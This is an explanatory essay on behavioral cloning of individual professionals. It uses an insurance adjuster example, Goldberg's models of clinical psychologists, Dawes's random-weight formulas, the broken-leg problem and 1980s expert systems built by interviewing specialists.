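# What behavioral cloning of individual professionals captures and what it leaves out

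## What can be learned from recordings of one expert

In behavioral cloning, a machine learning model learns a task from a record of a human expert at work by predicting what the expert did. Given a new case, it produces the action the expert would probably have taken. The name dates from experiments with simulated flying and pole balancing around 1990, but the idea of copying one professional is older. By 1970 psychologists had fitted statistical models to the judgments of individual clinicians. In 2025 and 2026 companies built AI copies of particular employees. People often confuse whether such a copy acts like the person with whether it does the job well.

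Suppose an insurance adjuster has decided 1,000 car damage claims, and the insurer has kept a file on each with the photographs, the repair estimate, the claimant's history and the adjuster's decision to pay or deny.

Those files reflect much of how she works. The claims she pays show how she weighs a suspicious photograph against a clean history. The files also contain her slips, such as a claim she denied late on a Friday but would have paid on Monday. They reflect a bias, since she denies claims on older cars more readily than the cars' condition warrants, and a shortcut, since she approves estimates from one repair shop almost unread because she trusts the owner. Some aim guides these decisions, perhaps to pay what the insurer owes and no more, perhaps to keep her queue short, but the files show it only through the decisions themselves.

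The files are incomplete in other ways. She denied one claim after a phone call in which the driver's story changed, but nobody made a note of the call. She rarely wrote down her reasons, and there are no flood claims in the files because she has never handled one. Every entry has the same form, a case followed by a decision, so a denial based on good judgment looks the same as one she made because she was tired.

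### The training objective

A *situation* is the information recorded about a case when the expert makes a decision (usually called a "state" in machine-learning papers), and an *action* is what the expert then did. A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of the expert's work, stored as situations paired with actions. The adjuster's decision on one claim does not affect the next claim, so each of her demonstrations is one step long. A pilot's demonstration may have thousands of steps, with each action changing the situation that follows.

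The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that the learner receives only the action the expert selected, a "hard label". A denial that the adjuster agonized over for an hour and one that took her ten seconds therefore get the same label in the training data.

Behavioral cloning then chooses the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to maximize the summed log-probability of the recorded actions:

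$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation in the $i$-th recorded decision, $a_i$ is the action the adjuster took, $N$ is 1,000, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. Other sources write the same objective in different forms. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) averages the terms and minimizes the negative of that average, while *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) sums over every step of every recorded run.

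If the adjuster paid 18 of 20 claims that look the same in the files and denied the other 2, a model that gives paying a probability $p$ scores $18 \log p + 2 \log(1-p)$ on them. With natural logarithms, the score is about −13.9 at $p = 0.5$ and −9.4 at $p = 0.99$. It is highest, about −6.5, at $p = 0.9$, her actual rate of payment. Training therefore pulls the model toward matching how often she paid and denied such claims.

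The best value of $p$ does not depend on whether she was right. If an auditor later found that all 20 claims were fraudulent and added that outcome to the files, the best value would still be 0.9, because the sum has no term for outcomes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, make the same distinction between the two main ways of training an agent. Imitation learning has only the recorded runs, without the reward signal that reinforcement learning uses.

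A *reward function* is a formula that represents the expert's goals by scoring situations or outcomes. For the adjuster, it might subtract a point for every hundred dollars wrongly paid or withheld and another for every week of delay. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, says a human expert can teach a machine by grading what it does or by showing it what to do, but cloning uses only the second method.

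The formula is also worth having because it still applies after changes that make a policy outdated. If the insurer doubles its deductible, the adjuster's old pattern of decisions becomes a poor guide, but the aim of paying what is owed remains a good one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) is about extracting a reward function from observed behavior. This approach also assumes that the adjuster has one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines the claim that every goal amounts to maximizing a running total of reward, and sets out to specify the conditions under which it holds. A person who wants to be fair on some days and quick on others may not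 meet those conditions.

### Acting like the expert and doing the job well

*Fidelity* is how closely a clone's actions match those of the person it copies. *Performance* is how well the work is done, judged by outcomes. One clone of the adjuster might agree with her on 97 percent of new claims, but the claims they disagree on are all expensive staged accidents that she would have caught. Another might agree with her on only 90 percent, mostly because it pays valid claims on older cars that she would have turned down. The second clone has lower fidelity but may well perform better.

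Sriraman and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that limits the difference in expected reward between any two policies. The limit shrinks to zero as the runs the policies produce become statistically indistinguishable. A perfect copy therefore performs exactly as well as the expert and has the same faults. The limit is also tight, meaning that for any two policies, some reward function makes the difference about as large as the theorem allows. An imperfect copy may therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on a reward function that the recordings do not contain.

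### Slips and standing errors

If all 20 of the similar claims deserved payment, her two denials were slips. Such slips are *random error*, which is variation in a person's decisions on identical cases. The trained model gives paying a probability of 0.9, and its builder must choose how to turn that probability into actions. If the clone draws its actions in proportion to the probabilities, it will deny one claim in ten, as she did. If it always takes the most probable action, it will pay every claim and avoid her errors.

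*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves two general results. A model that exactly reproduces the probabilities of the experts' choices can never outperform the best expert in its data. But a model trained on a single expert whose only mistakes are uniformly random does outperform that expert if it concentrates on its most probable choices. This report calls this the *clean-up effect*. The clone works more steadily than the expert because training has averaged out the random error.

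The clean-up effect can also make a clone match an expert's individual decisions more often but her overall habits less closely. On new claims of the same sort, the clone that always pays will agree with the adjuster 90 percent of the time. The clone that pays at random 90 percent of the time will agree with her only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because its slips and hers usually fall on different claims. But it reproduces her denial rate, while the clone that always pays does not.

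The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes unlimited data. Sriraman and colleagues ask how many recordings it takes to match an expert who never slips when the recordings come from one who does. At each step their noisy expert follows the clean policy with probability $1-\eta$ and a noise policy with probability $\eta$. Once slips are common enough that a typical run contains one, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the run, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ for a run of $H$ steps, which is one over the chance of a run with no slips. In one of their experiments, the task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 with a one-in-five chance of corruption at each step, so only about one run in a thousand was clean. Cloning from a fixed record did much worse there than methods that could query the same noisy teacher about situations the learner had reached. The problem hardly arises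 for an adjuster who makes separate decisions, but it matters a great deal for anyone whose work is a long chain of steps, especially once the expert has left and can no longer answer questions.

The averaging that removes an expert's slips makes her *systematic errors*, the mistakes she makes in the same direction every time, more regular. Suppose the adjuster paid 19 of 20 claims from her trusted repair shop, and five of them were padded. Paying is by far the most probable action, so a clone that always takes the most probable action pays all 20, including the one she checked more closely and didn't pay.

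It can also remove good judgment. If the two denials among the 20 similar claims followed phone calls that nobody noted, the training data would be the same as if the denials were slips. The fitted probability would still be 0.9, and the steadier clone would pay two claims that she had good reason to refuse. The calls are *unrecorded information*, something the expert knew and acted on that the recording does not contain. One way to tell the two cases apart is to show her the same claims again, with everything she knew at the time, and see whether she changes her mind. Fingerprint examiners, for example, reversed some of their own opinions when they saw the same prints weeks later, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein.

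A clone can also learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's actions in the record but doesn't cause them. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

### Knowledge the expert cannot state

Asking the adjuster how she decides would only partly fill the gaps, because much of her skill is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first examples were riding a bicycle and swimming, which people do well with no idea, or a wrong one, of how they keep their balance or stay afloat. He extended the point to medical diagnosis, which students cannot learn from textbooks without practice at the bedside. His better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", appeared a few years later in *The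 Tacit Dimension*.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a related conclusion in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), where he argued that "knowledge-how cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that". He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because applying a maxim at the right moment takes intelligence, and so would applying a further maxim about when to use the first. Philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for a long time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, but since about 2001 some have argued instead that knowing how to do something is knowing, in a practical way, a fact about a way to do it.

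We can clone an expert's behavior without settling that dispute. If skill shows in what people do, as Ryle held, a record of their actions is a reasonable place to look for it, and the adjuster need not explain anything. But the clues she relies on have to be in the recording, whether or not she could name them. Polanyi gives an example of how a recording can lose them. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of Gold, whom they suspected of being his accomplice, Fuchs hesitated. He recognized Gold only when he saw a film of him walking. Similarly, a clone that has the photographs of the damaged car but not the driver's voice may lack clues the adjuster used.

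### One adjuster or the whole office

The insurer could also train on *pooled records*, the files of all its adjusters. This changes which variation counts as random. *Noise* describes an audit of a real insurance company in which claims adjusters looking at identical claims differed in their payouts by a median of 43 percent, as strategy+business reports. Executives asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments gave a median answer of 10 percent. The book separates the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to the next from the differences between people, some of whom are harsher overall and some of whom react differently to particular cases. A clone trained on one harsh adjuster's files will reproduce her harshness, because it is systematic there. In pooled files, her harshness is one deviation among many and will average out if her colleagues deviate in other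 directions.

A model trained on many experts can be much more accurate than any one of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew the right answer to only a fifth of the questions about an invented world. The model answered more than 80 percent correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The experts' wrong answers were random, while their right answers matched, so the right answer was usually the most common. When the model instead drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Combining experts works less well when they make the same mistakes, and Abreu and colleagues note that people often share misconceptions. Adjusters who trained under the same manager, for example, may all trust the same repair shop.

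A model trained on pooled records can also lose what the adjuster does better than anyone else, such as spotting a staged accident. It keeps her skill if the office sends her most of the suspicious claims, because most of the recorded decisions on such claims are then hers. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. Otherwise the model learns the habits of the majority. Even a very good model trained on pooled records is a poor guide to what she would do, since Abreu and colleagues describe its training target as a group of people rather than one person.

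Pooled files cover more kinds of claims, since somebody in the office has probably handled a flood. A model trained on them can decide a flood claim, and its performance can be measured once the outcome is known. However, testing how closely it matches the adjuster requires a flood claim that she has decided herself.

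## Statistical models of clinical psychologists

A researcher needs an expert's decisions and the true answers for the same cases to measure both how closely a copy resembles the expert and how well it does the job. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, had both for 29 clinical psychologists. He fitted a simple formula to each one's judgments, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were fitted to.

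Goldberg had in mind people who rarely learn how their cases end, such as a psychologist who rates callers to a suicide prevention center. Researchers can fit a formula directly to outcomes when these are on record, but otherwise they have only the psychologist's ratings to fit. Goldberg thought such ratings combined a reasonably sound strategy with the effects of boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, and he asked whether a formula could keep the strategy without those effects.

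### The 861 profiles

Testing the idea still required cases with known answers, so Goldberg used records the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (the patient has lost contact with reality) or neurosis (the patient is disturbed but still in touch with it). Slightly under half were psychotic. Every patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores, most of which show how far the patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder. The psychologists judged each patient from the profile alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

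Meehl had picked this task because it looked like a bad one for simple formulas. Clinicians who used the test believed that the pattern of scores mattered, so that a high score on one scale might mean something different depending on the others. Goldberg's formula ignored patterns and just added up the scores, each with its own weight:

$$\hat{Y}_s = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_{11}X_{11}$$

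Here $X_1$ to $X_{11}$ are a patient's scores and $\hat{Y}_s$ is the rating the formula predicts. For each psychologist, least-squares regression finds the weights $b$ that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. It does not use the true diagnoses. This is behavioral cloning with a very small model, because minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing the log-probability of the ratings when they follow a bell curve of constant width around the prediction.

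Psychologists call the method *judgmental bootstrapping* (unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called the bootstrap). In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) describes it as translating an expert's rules into a quantitative model, and counts three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions. Dawes notes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, had proposed something similar for judges of corn in 1923.

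Goldberg scored both the psychologists and the models by the correlation between their ratings and the true diagnoses, which he called validity. A validity of 0 means the ratings are no help, and 1 means a perfect match. The typical psychologist scored .28 and the typical model .31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied, and the other four scored lower by at most about .01.

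A formula can do well on the cases used to fit it and fail on new ones, so Goldberg also fitted models to part of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The models' advantage on the new cases was small, but 86 percent of them still did better than the psychologists they were modeled on when fitted to half the profiles, and 72 percent did when fitted to only a tenth, or 86 profiles.

### The lens model equation

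Goldberg explained the result with an equation that researchers had derived in 1964 from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswik pictured a person as seeing the world through a set of imperfect clues, as if through a lens. The equation compares two regressions on the same clues. One predicts the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores and is the model described above. The other predicts the true diagnoses from the same scores, and researchers need it only for the analysis. The psychologist's validity, $r_a$, is then

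$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. It was .46, so no linear formula could have done better on these patients.

$R_s$ measures the model's fidelity as the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the ratings the model predicts. The typical value was .77, so the typical model accounted for about 59 percent (.77 squared) of the variation in its psychologist's ratings.

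$G$, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, was .68. It measures how closely predictions made with the psychologist's weights track those made with the best weights.

$C$ is the correlation between the part of the ratings that the psychologist's model fails to predict and the part of the diagnoses that the best weighted sum fails to predict. A positive value suggests that the psychologist used a valid pattern that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a telling combination of scores. Here $C$ was .08. The two square roots multiply $C$ by the size of the unexplained parts, which was .89 for the diagnoses and .64 for the ratings.

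The model applies the psychologist's weights in the same way every time, so its own $R_s$ is 1, the second term is zero, and its validity is $G R_e$, or .68 × .46 = .31. For the psychologist, the first term is .31 × .77 = .24 and the second is .08 × .89 × .64 = .05. Their sum is .29, which differs slightly from the .28 Goldberg reports because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people.

Subtracting one validity from the other gives the model's advantage:

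$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Departing from their own weights lowered the typical psychologist's validity by .072, while whatever they saw beyond the weighted sum raised it by .046. Neither effect applies to the model, so its validity is about .03 higher than the psychologist's.

Researchers often call $R_s$ "consistency", which can mislead because both fatigue and subtle reasoning lower it. A psychologist who flawlessly followed a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to reproduce would also have an $R_s$ below 1. Goldberg relied here on a decade of earlier research in which linear equations predicted experts' judgments about as well as the experts' own reliability allowed, which would leave little room for subtle reasoning.

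The balance also varied between settings. Among 181 patients from one setting, $C$ was .19 and the typical psychologist scored .20 against the model's .13, so the model had left out something useful in the psychologist's judgment. In a sample of only 42 patients from another setting, $C$ was −.16. The psychologists' departures from their own weights made their judgments less accurate there, and they scored .15 against the models' .25.

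### Good and bad judges, and their average

Regression removes a psychologist's random errors, as described earlier, but it keeps the consistent ones, such as always giving a particular scale too much weight. The least accurate psychologist had a validity of .14, and the model of that psychologist, which was the least accurate model, had a validity of .16. The most accurate psychologist had a validity of .39. The most accurate model reached .43, but it was based on a different psychologist, whose own validity was .36.

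Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient improved validity more than modeling a typical psychologist did. The averaged ratings had a validity of .35, which fell to .33 when Goldberg fitted a model to them. The rise in $R_s$ from .77 to .89 suggests that averaging had already canceled most of the random error, so a model had little left to remove. $C$ had also risen from .08 to .13, so ignoring patterns could lower the model's validity more. Averaging also offsets one psychologist's bias with another's, as pooling records does, but it requires every psychologist to rate every patient.

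### Dawes and the random weights

Goldberg's explanation assumed that the regression had captured something worthwhile in each psychologist's judgment. Robyn Dawes, his colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, had argued the same in 1971. Dawes retracted this in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether linear formulas might generally be better than people, regardless of who supplied the weights.

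Dawes had an assistant build formulas with random weights. They put all the clues on a common scale, reversed any clue for which a higher value predicted a lower outcome, and drew the size of each weight at random. They built 10,000 formulas for each data set and averaged their validities. The table gives the results Dawes published in 1979, including those for formulas that weight every clue equally.

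| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from MMPI profiles | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, predicted by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
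| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

On Goldberg's patients, the validity of models of trained psychologists was .01 higher than that of random weights. The validity of any linear formula is its $G$ multiplied by $R_e$, which is .46 for these patients, so dividing validity by .46 gives $G$. The average $G$ is about .65 for random weights, .68 for the models of psychologists, and .74 for equal weights. On this evidence, years of clinical training had produced weights hardly better than random ones and worse than equal weights on all 11 scales.

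Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights usually give similar answers. For two uncorrelated clues, each with a variance of 1, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have reversed weights, but they have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so they correlate at .80. If the clues correlate at .5, the sums correlate at .93. An equal-weight formula is in effect the average of all the random ones, so their individual errors partly cancel. This is why it does better than the average random formula, just as the psychologists averaged together did better than the typical one.

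The random formulas still used the right clues and weighted each in the right direction. Dawes thought expertise lay in knowing those clues and their directions. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. Among Goldberg's patients, too, choosing the scales mattered far more than fine-tuning their weights. A formula that adds three of the MMPI scales and subtracts two, with no other weighting, reached a validity of .44, well above the .34 for equal weights on all 11 scales and close to the ceiling of .46. Goldberg had derived this formula with the help of known diagnoses.

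If almost any sensible formula is more accurate than the expert, a clone's greater accuracy is no evidence that it has learned how that expert thinks. A close match with the expert's ratings is not strong evidence either, because very different weights can produce similar ratings. Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because the data fit them too easily. But in 1972 he was reluctant to give up the idea that a model could distill an expert's skill, and wrote only that his new explanation "may" be right.

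Goldberg's results for individuals suggest that the models captured something about the particular psychologist. In his table, the models of the ten most accurate psychologists have an average validity of about .38 and those of the ten least accurate about .22, compared with .30 for random weights. These differences from random weights largely cancel in the average of all 29 psychologists, which is the figure Dawes used in his comparison. But without outcome data, no one can tell whether the psychologist they are copying is accurate. Goldberg looked for a sign that would reliably identify the best judge and found none. A psychologist's accuracy was unrelated to how well the linear model fitted their judgments.

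### Later tests

Studies have continued to support the finding that models outperform the people they copy. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the equation with results from many studies and concluded that such models improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He also compared them with equal weights but did not establish general conditions under which either performs better.

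The one published exception that Dawes knew of concerned 43 bank loan officers, who used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms and their models about 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their own model. Goldberg then reanalyzed the data. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, and after he rescaled them, 72 percent of the models did better than their officers. A clone can thus lose to the original because its builder fed it the numbers in an awkward form. (Neither side did best. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.)

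Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) gathered lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The published version (2008) has 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the earlier version, people had an average validity of .55 and their models had an average of .64. The .64 figure is the product $G R_e$ rather than the result of a test on new cases, so it probably overstates the models' validity somewhat.

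Their comparison of experts and novices bears on Dawes's objection. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices, but that the two groups' weights matched the task equally well. If that is right, a linear model of an expert has little advantage over a linear model of a beginner, because both models apply their weights consistently. They also found that replacing people with their models helped less when the people had more expertise, possibly because experts use clues in ways that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

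Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the random-weights test on hiring. Psychologists with doctorates had rated 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then given each candidate an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel tested whether the overall ratings or formulas combining the same seven ratings better predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance. The psychologists' overall ratings correlated .17, .16 and .13 with the supervisors' ratings in the three samples. Formulas with random weights, drawn once and applied to every candidate, averaged .18, .34 and .24. In two of the samples, all 10,000 random formulas predicted performance better than the psychologists did.

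Yu and Kuncel then drew new random weights for each candidate, which removes consistency as well as good weighting. The averages dropped to .09, .16 and .12, and in two samples the psychologists were hardly more accurate than that. This supports Dawes on the value of consistency, but it cannot show how a copy of one psychologist would have performed, because each had assessed too few candidates to be studied separately. Each sample combined 23 to 30 assessors, so steady differences in leniency between them also lower the group's measured accuracy.

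In a much larger study of courtroom judges, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) examined decisions in New York on whether to release defendants before trial. Their main algorithm learned from outcomes, which makes it ordinary statistical prediction rather than cloning. In simulations it released as many people as the judges did, 73.6 percent, but cut the rate of missed court dates by 24.7 percent. They also modeled the judges' own decisions, compared this "predicted judge" with the real ones, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. Goldberg had said much the same about psychologists with 11 test scores, and here it appears to hold for professionals who met people face to face. However, a model can improve on the judges by removing their noise even if its weights are no better than random ones, so the comparison does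 not answer Dawes.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the movies that night. Any sensible person who learned that the professor had just broken a leg would ignore the formula. A "broken leg" now means a rare fact that settles a case but that the model cannot take into account.

Such a fact is missing from the data used to model the expert, like the phone calls behind the adjuster's two denials. The regression treats the expert's response to the fact as random error, so it scores the next such case from the usual clues.

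Nothing like this could happen in Goldberg's study, because the psychologists saw only the profiles. Dawes acknowledged that the research compared people and formulas on the same codable information, and that a clinician may know things nobody has coded. The tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected provide some evidence of this. $C$ averaged .03 when the experimenters gave people the clues and .13 when people had to find or assess the clues themselves, which suggests that people in the second group of tasks were using information the researchers had left out of their models. The models' advantage was also smaller in those tasks.

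How much harm the loss does depends on how often broken-leg cases occur and how well people recognize them. Yu and Kuncel argue that real cases are rare by definition, and that people see them too often because a red flag makes a compelling story. The hiring psychologists may well have had résumés and personal impressions that the formulas lacked, but they were still less accurate. Dawes also raised a problem of fairness. When a committee admits a student with low scores because of a special talent, it turns away someone with higher scores who might have shown an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked.

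The bail data allowed a more direct check. If the most lenient judges owed their results to things they noticed in court, the people they released should have been less likely to offend than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues found no such difference. They also found that even if everyone the lenient judges had jailed would have offended if released, the outcome-trained algorithm would have kept 58 percent of its reduction in crime. These tests concern judges as a group, so they could miss an individual judge who is good at spotting exceptional defendants.

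In practice, organizations have seldom trusted a formula to handle exceptional cases. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's five-scale formula and dropped it because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who was more accurate overall. Dawes also knew of four universities that used a linear formula in admissions, but only to screen applicants. People chose among those above the cutoff.

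## Expert systems built by interviewing specialists

Goldberg never asked the psychologists how they weighed the test scores, because he could work out the weights from their ratings using regression. In the 1980s many companies instead asked a specialist, often one about to retire, to explain how he worked, and programmed his answers as rules. The result was an *expert system*, a program meant to solve problems in a narrow field as a human specialist would. *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences* (Durkin, 1990) cites a 1987 finding that over two-thirds of the Fortune 1000 companies had expert system projects under development.

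A program built from one expert's knowledge is a clone of that person, even though nobody trained it on recorded decisions. The expert describes the policy in words, so the program can contain only what they manage to describe.

### Soup sterilizers and locomotives

Aldo Cimino was Campbell Soup's expert on the large cookers that sterilized its cans. He was retiring after 44 years, according to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, and in 1985 the company had an expert system built, reportedly to replace him instead of training apprentices. Texas Instruments helped develop the system, which had about 150 rules. Oravec says it gauged how long to cook the soup, but The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985), the text of an exhibit, describes a program for diagnosing faults in the cookers. The rule it prints is plainly about repairs: if the temperature of a certain cooling spray is off, the air signals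 to and from its controller are correct, and the valve is not open, then the valve is at fault.

The museum presented the program as one of several hundred expert systems in industrial use, but gave no figures on how often its diagnoses were right or Cimino would have agreed with them. The program's later reputation is mixed. *Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)* (Oravec, 2014) makes it the main case in a history that also covers the hype around such "canned experts" and the failures of other systems.

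General Electric (GE) published more about how its system worked. The system's knowledge came from David Smith, a senior field service engineer who knew how to find faults in diesel-electric locomotives. Train crews gave repair shops a list of symptoms, and inexperienced staff could waste hours on the wrong tests. Johnson and Bonissone's *Expert System for Diesel Electric Locomotive Repair* describes a program with about 530 rules. Roughly 330 dealt with diagnosis and repair, and the other 200 called up help such as drawings and video of the parts.

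The program used the symptoms to choose a set of possible faults, then worked backward from each one to prove it or rule it out. Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the proceedings of a 1983 workshop, includes some of the rules. One of them concludes that the fuel system is faulty if the engine is idling, the fuel pressure is below 38 pounds per square inch, and the reading came from the locomotive's own gauge, which is known to be accurate. If nobody has checked the gauge, the program searches for a rule that can establish whether it is accurate. It finds one that has the mechanic attach a second gauge, known to be good, and compare the two readings. If they match, the program accepts the low reading, records a fuel system fault, and starts checking the individual components.

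Each rule also has a number between −1 and 1 that indicates how strongly its conditions support its conclusion. In a clone trained on records, the data would determine such numbers.

GE delivered a prototype to its locomotive division in July 1983. Johnson and Bonissone reported "promising results" but no accuracy figures, and planned six months of field tests. They described the 530 rules as "partially representing" what the engineer knew, and intended to expand them to about 1,200. Varma (1999) reports that GE still relied on highly skilled field engineers like Smith to diagnose locomotives from onboard fault logs, and describes a new system that would reason from recorded cases.

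### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The interviewer, called a knowledge engineer, usually talked through some cases with the expert, drafted rules and ran the program on more cases. When the program gave a wrong answer, the two looked for a rule to change or add. In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's founders, described a program for diagnosing lung disease that was developed this way. Its builders used 100 carefully chosen cases to extract 55 rules from a specialist, who was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated to see wrong diagnoses follow logically from the rules he had given.

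Feigenbaum thought the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts, rather than of programming the reasoning, held the field back. This became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. The knowledge engineer starts out knowing little about the work, and the vocabulary an expert uses with outsiders is often too crude for solving hard problems. Sweet wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research at General Electric* that the company needed new software tools to build expert systems faster.

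Experts seldom said where a rule stopped applying, so a program could apply even a correct rule to cases it did not fit. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that these programs concentrate on a single task and often do not specify the limits of their knowledge. A mechanic who sees an unfamiliar engine may decide to call someone, but a program has no rule for doing so unless an interviewer thought to ask about it.

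### Do experts follow rules?

Feigenbaum believed that experts reason with rules of thumb that have become automatic. He wrote that people learning to tie their shoes think hard about each step, but after years of practice the knowledge is "compiled" and no longer needs attention. On this view, the rules are still in the expert's head, and a patient interviewer can recover them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, think that experts stop using the rules they learned as novices. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver follows a rule such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver has too much to attend to and copes by choosing a plan. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is entering a curve too fast but must still decide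 what to do. An expert simply slows down, which the brothers attribute to having learned from experience how to respond to each of thousands of kinds of situation.

If so, an expert pressed for rules in an interview falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner, and the resulting program performs like a beginner, only faster and more reliably. Feigenbaum had run into something like this. When he suggested a rule, the expert would agree, then add that it stopped being true once you had seen enough cases. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". Dreyfus and Dreyfus reply that expertise consists of exactly these special cases.

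Their evidence includes an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers read to him at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This shows that Kaplan could play well without much conscious calculation, but the result fits both views, because Feigenbaum's compiled rules would not need conscious attention either.

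Another reply is that rules may do the job well even if the expert does not follow them, as with Goldberg's formulas. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN, a Stanford program that used rules to choose antibiotics, on ten patients with meningitis. Eight specialists rated its choices alongside those of doctors without knowing which were which. They found 65 percent of the program's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. Ten patients is a small sample, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus still overstate their case when they claim that expert systems are "never as good as experts".

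If expertise consists of many remembered cases, training a model on those cases makes more sense than asking the expert for rules. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, saw this advantage in neural networks, which can learn from an expert's examples without a stated theory of the task. But he argued that the person who chooses the examples supplies the intelligence, and that the network cannot detect when its training no longer applies. After an upheaval like the 1973 oil crisis, even the human trainer may not know the right answers. Dreyfus was wrong to think that neural networks were probably getting their "deserved chance to fail", but his worry about changed circumstances still applies to a clone trained on a fixed record, especially if the expert has retired.

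### What experts leave out

Apart from the argument about rules, psychologists had their own reasons to distrust interviews. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would.

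An interview can therefore leave out a bias as well as a skill. The insurance adjuster probably doesn't know that she is too hard on owners of older cars, so she is unlikely to mention it to a knowledge engineer. A program built from her stated rules might treat those owners more fairly than a clone trained on her files, but also resemble her less.

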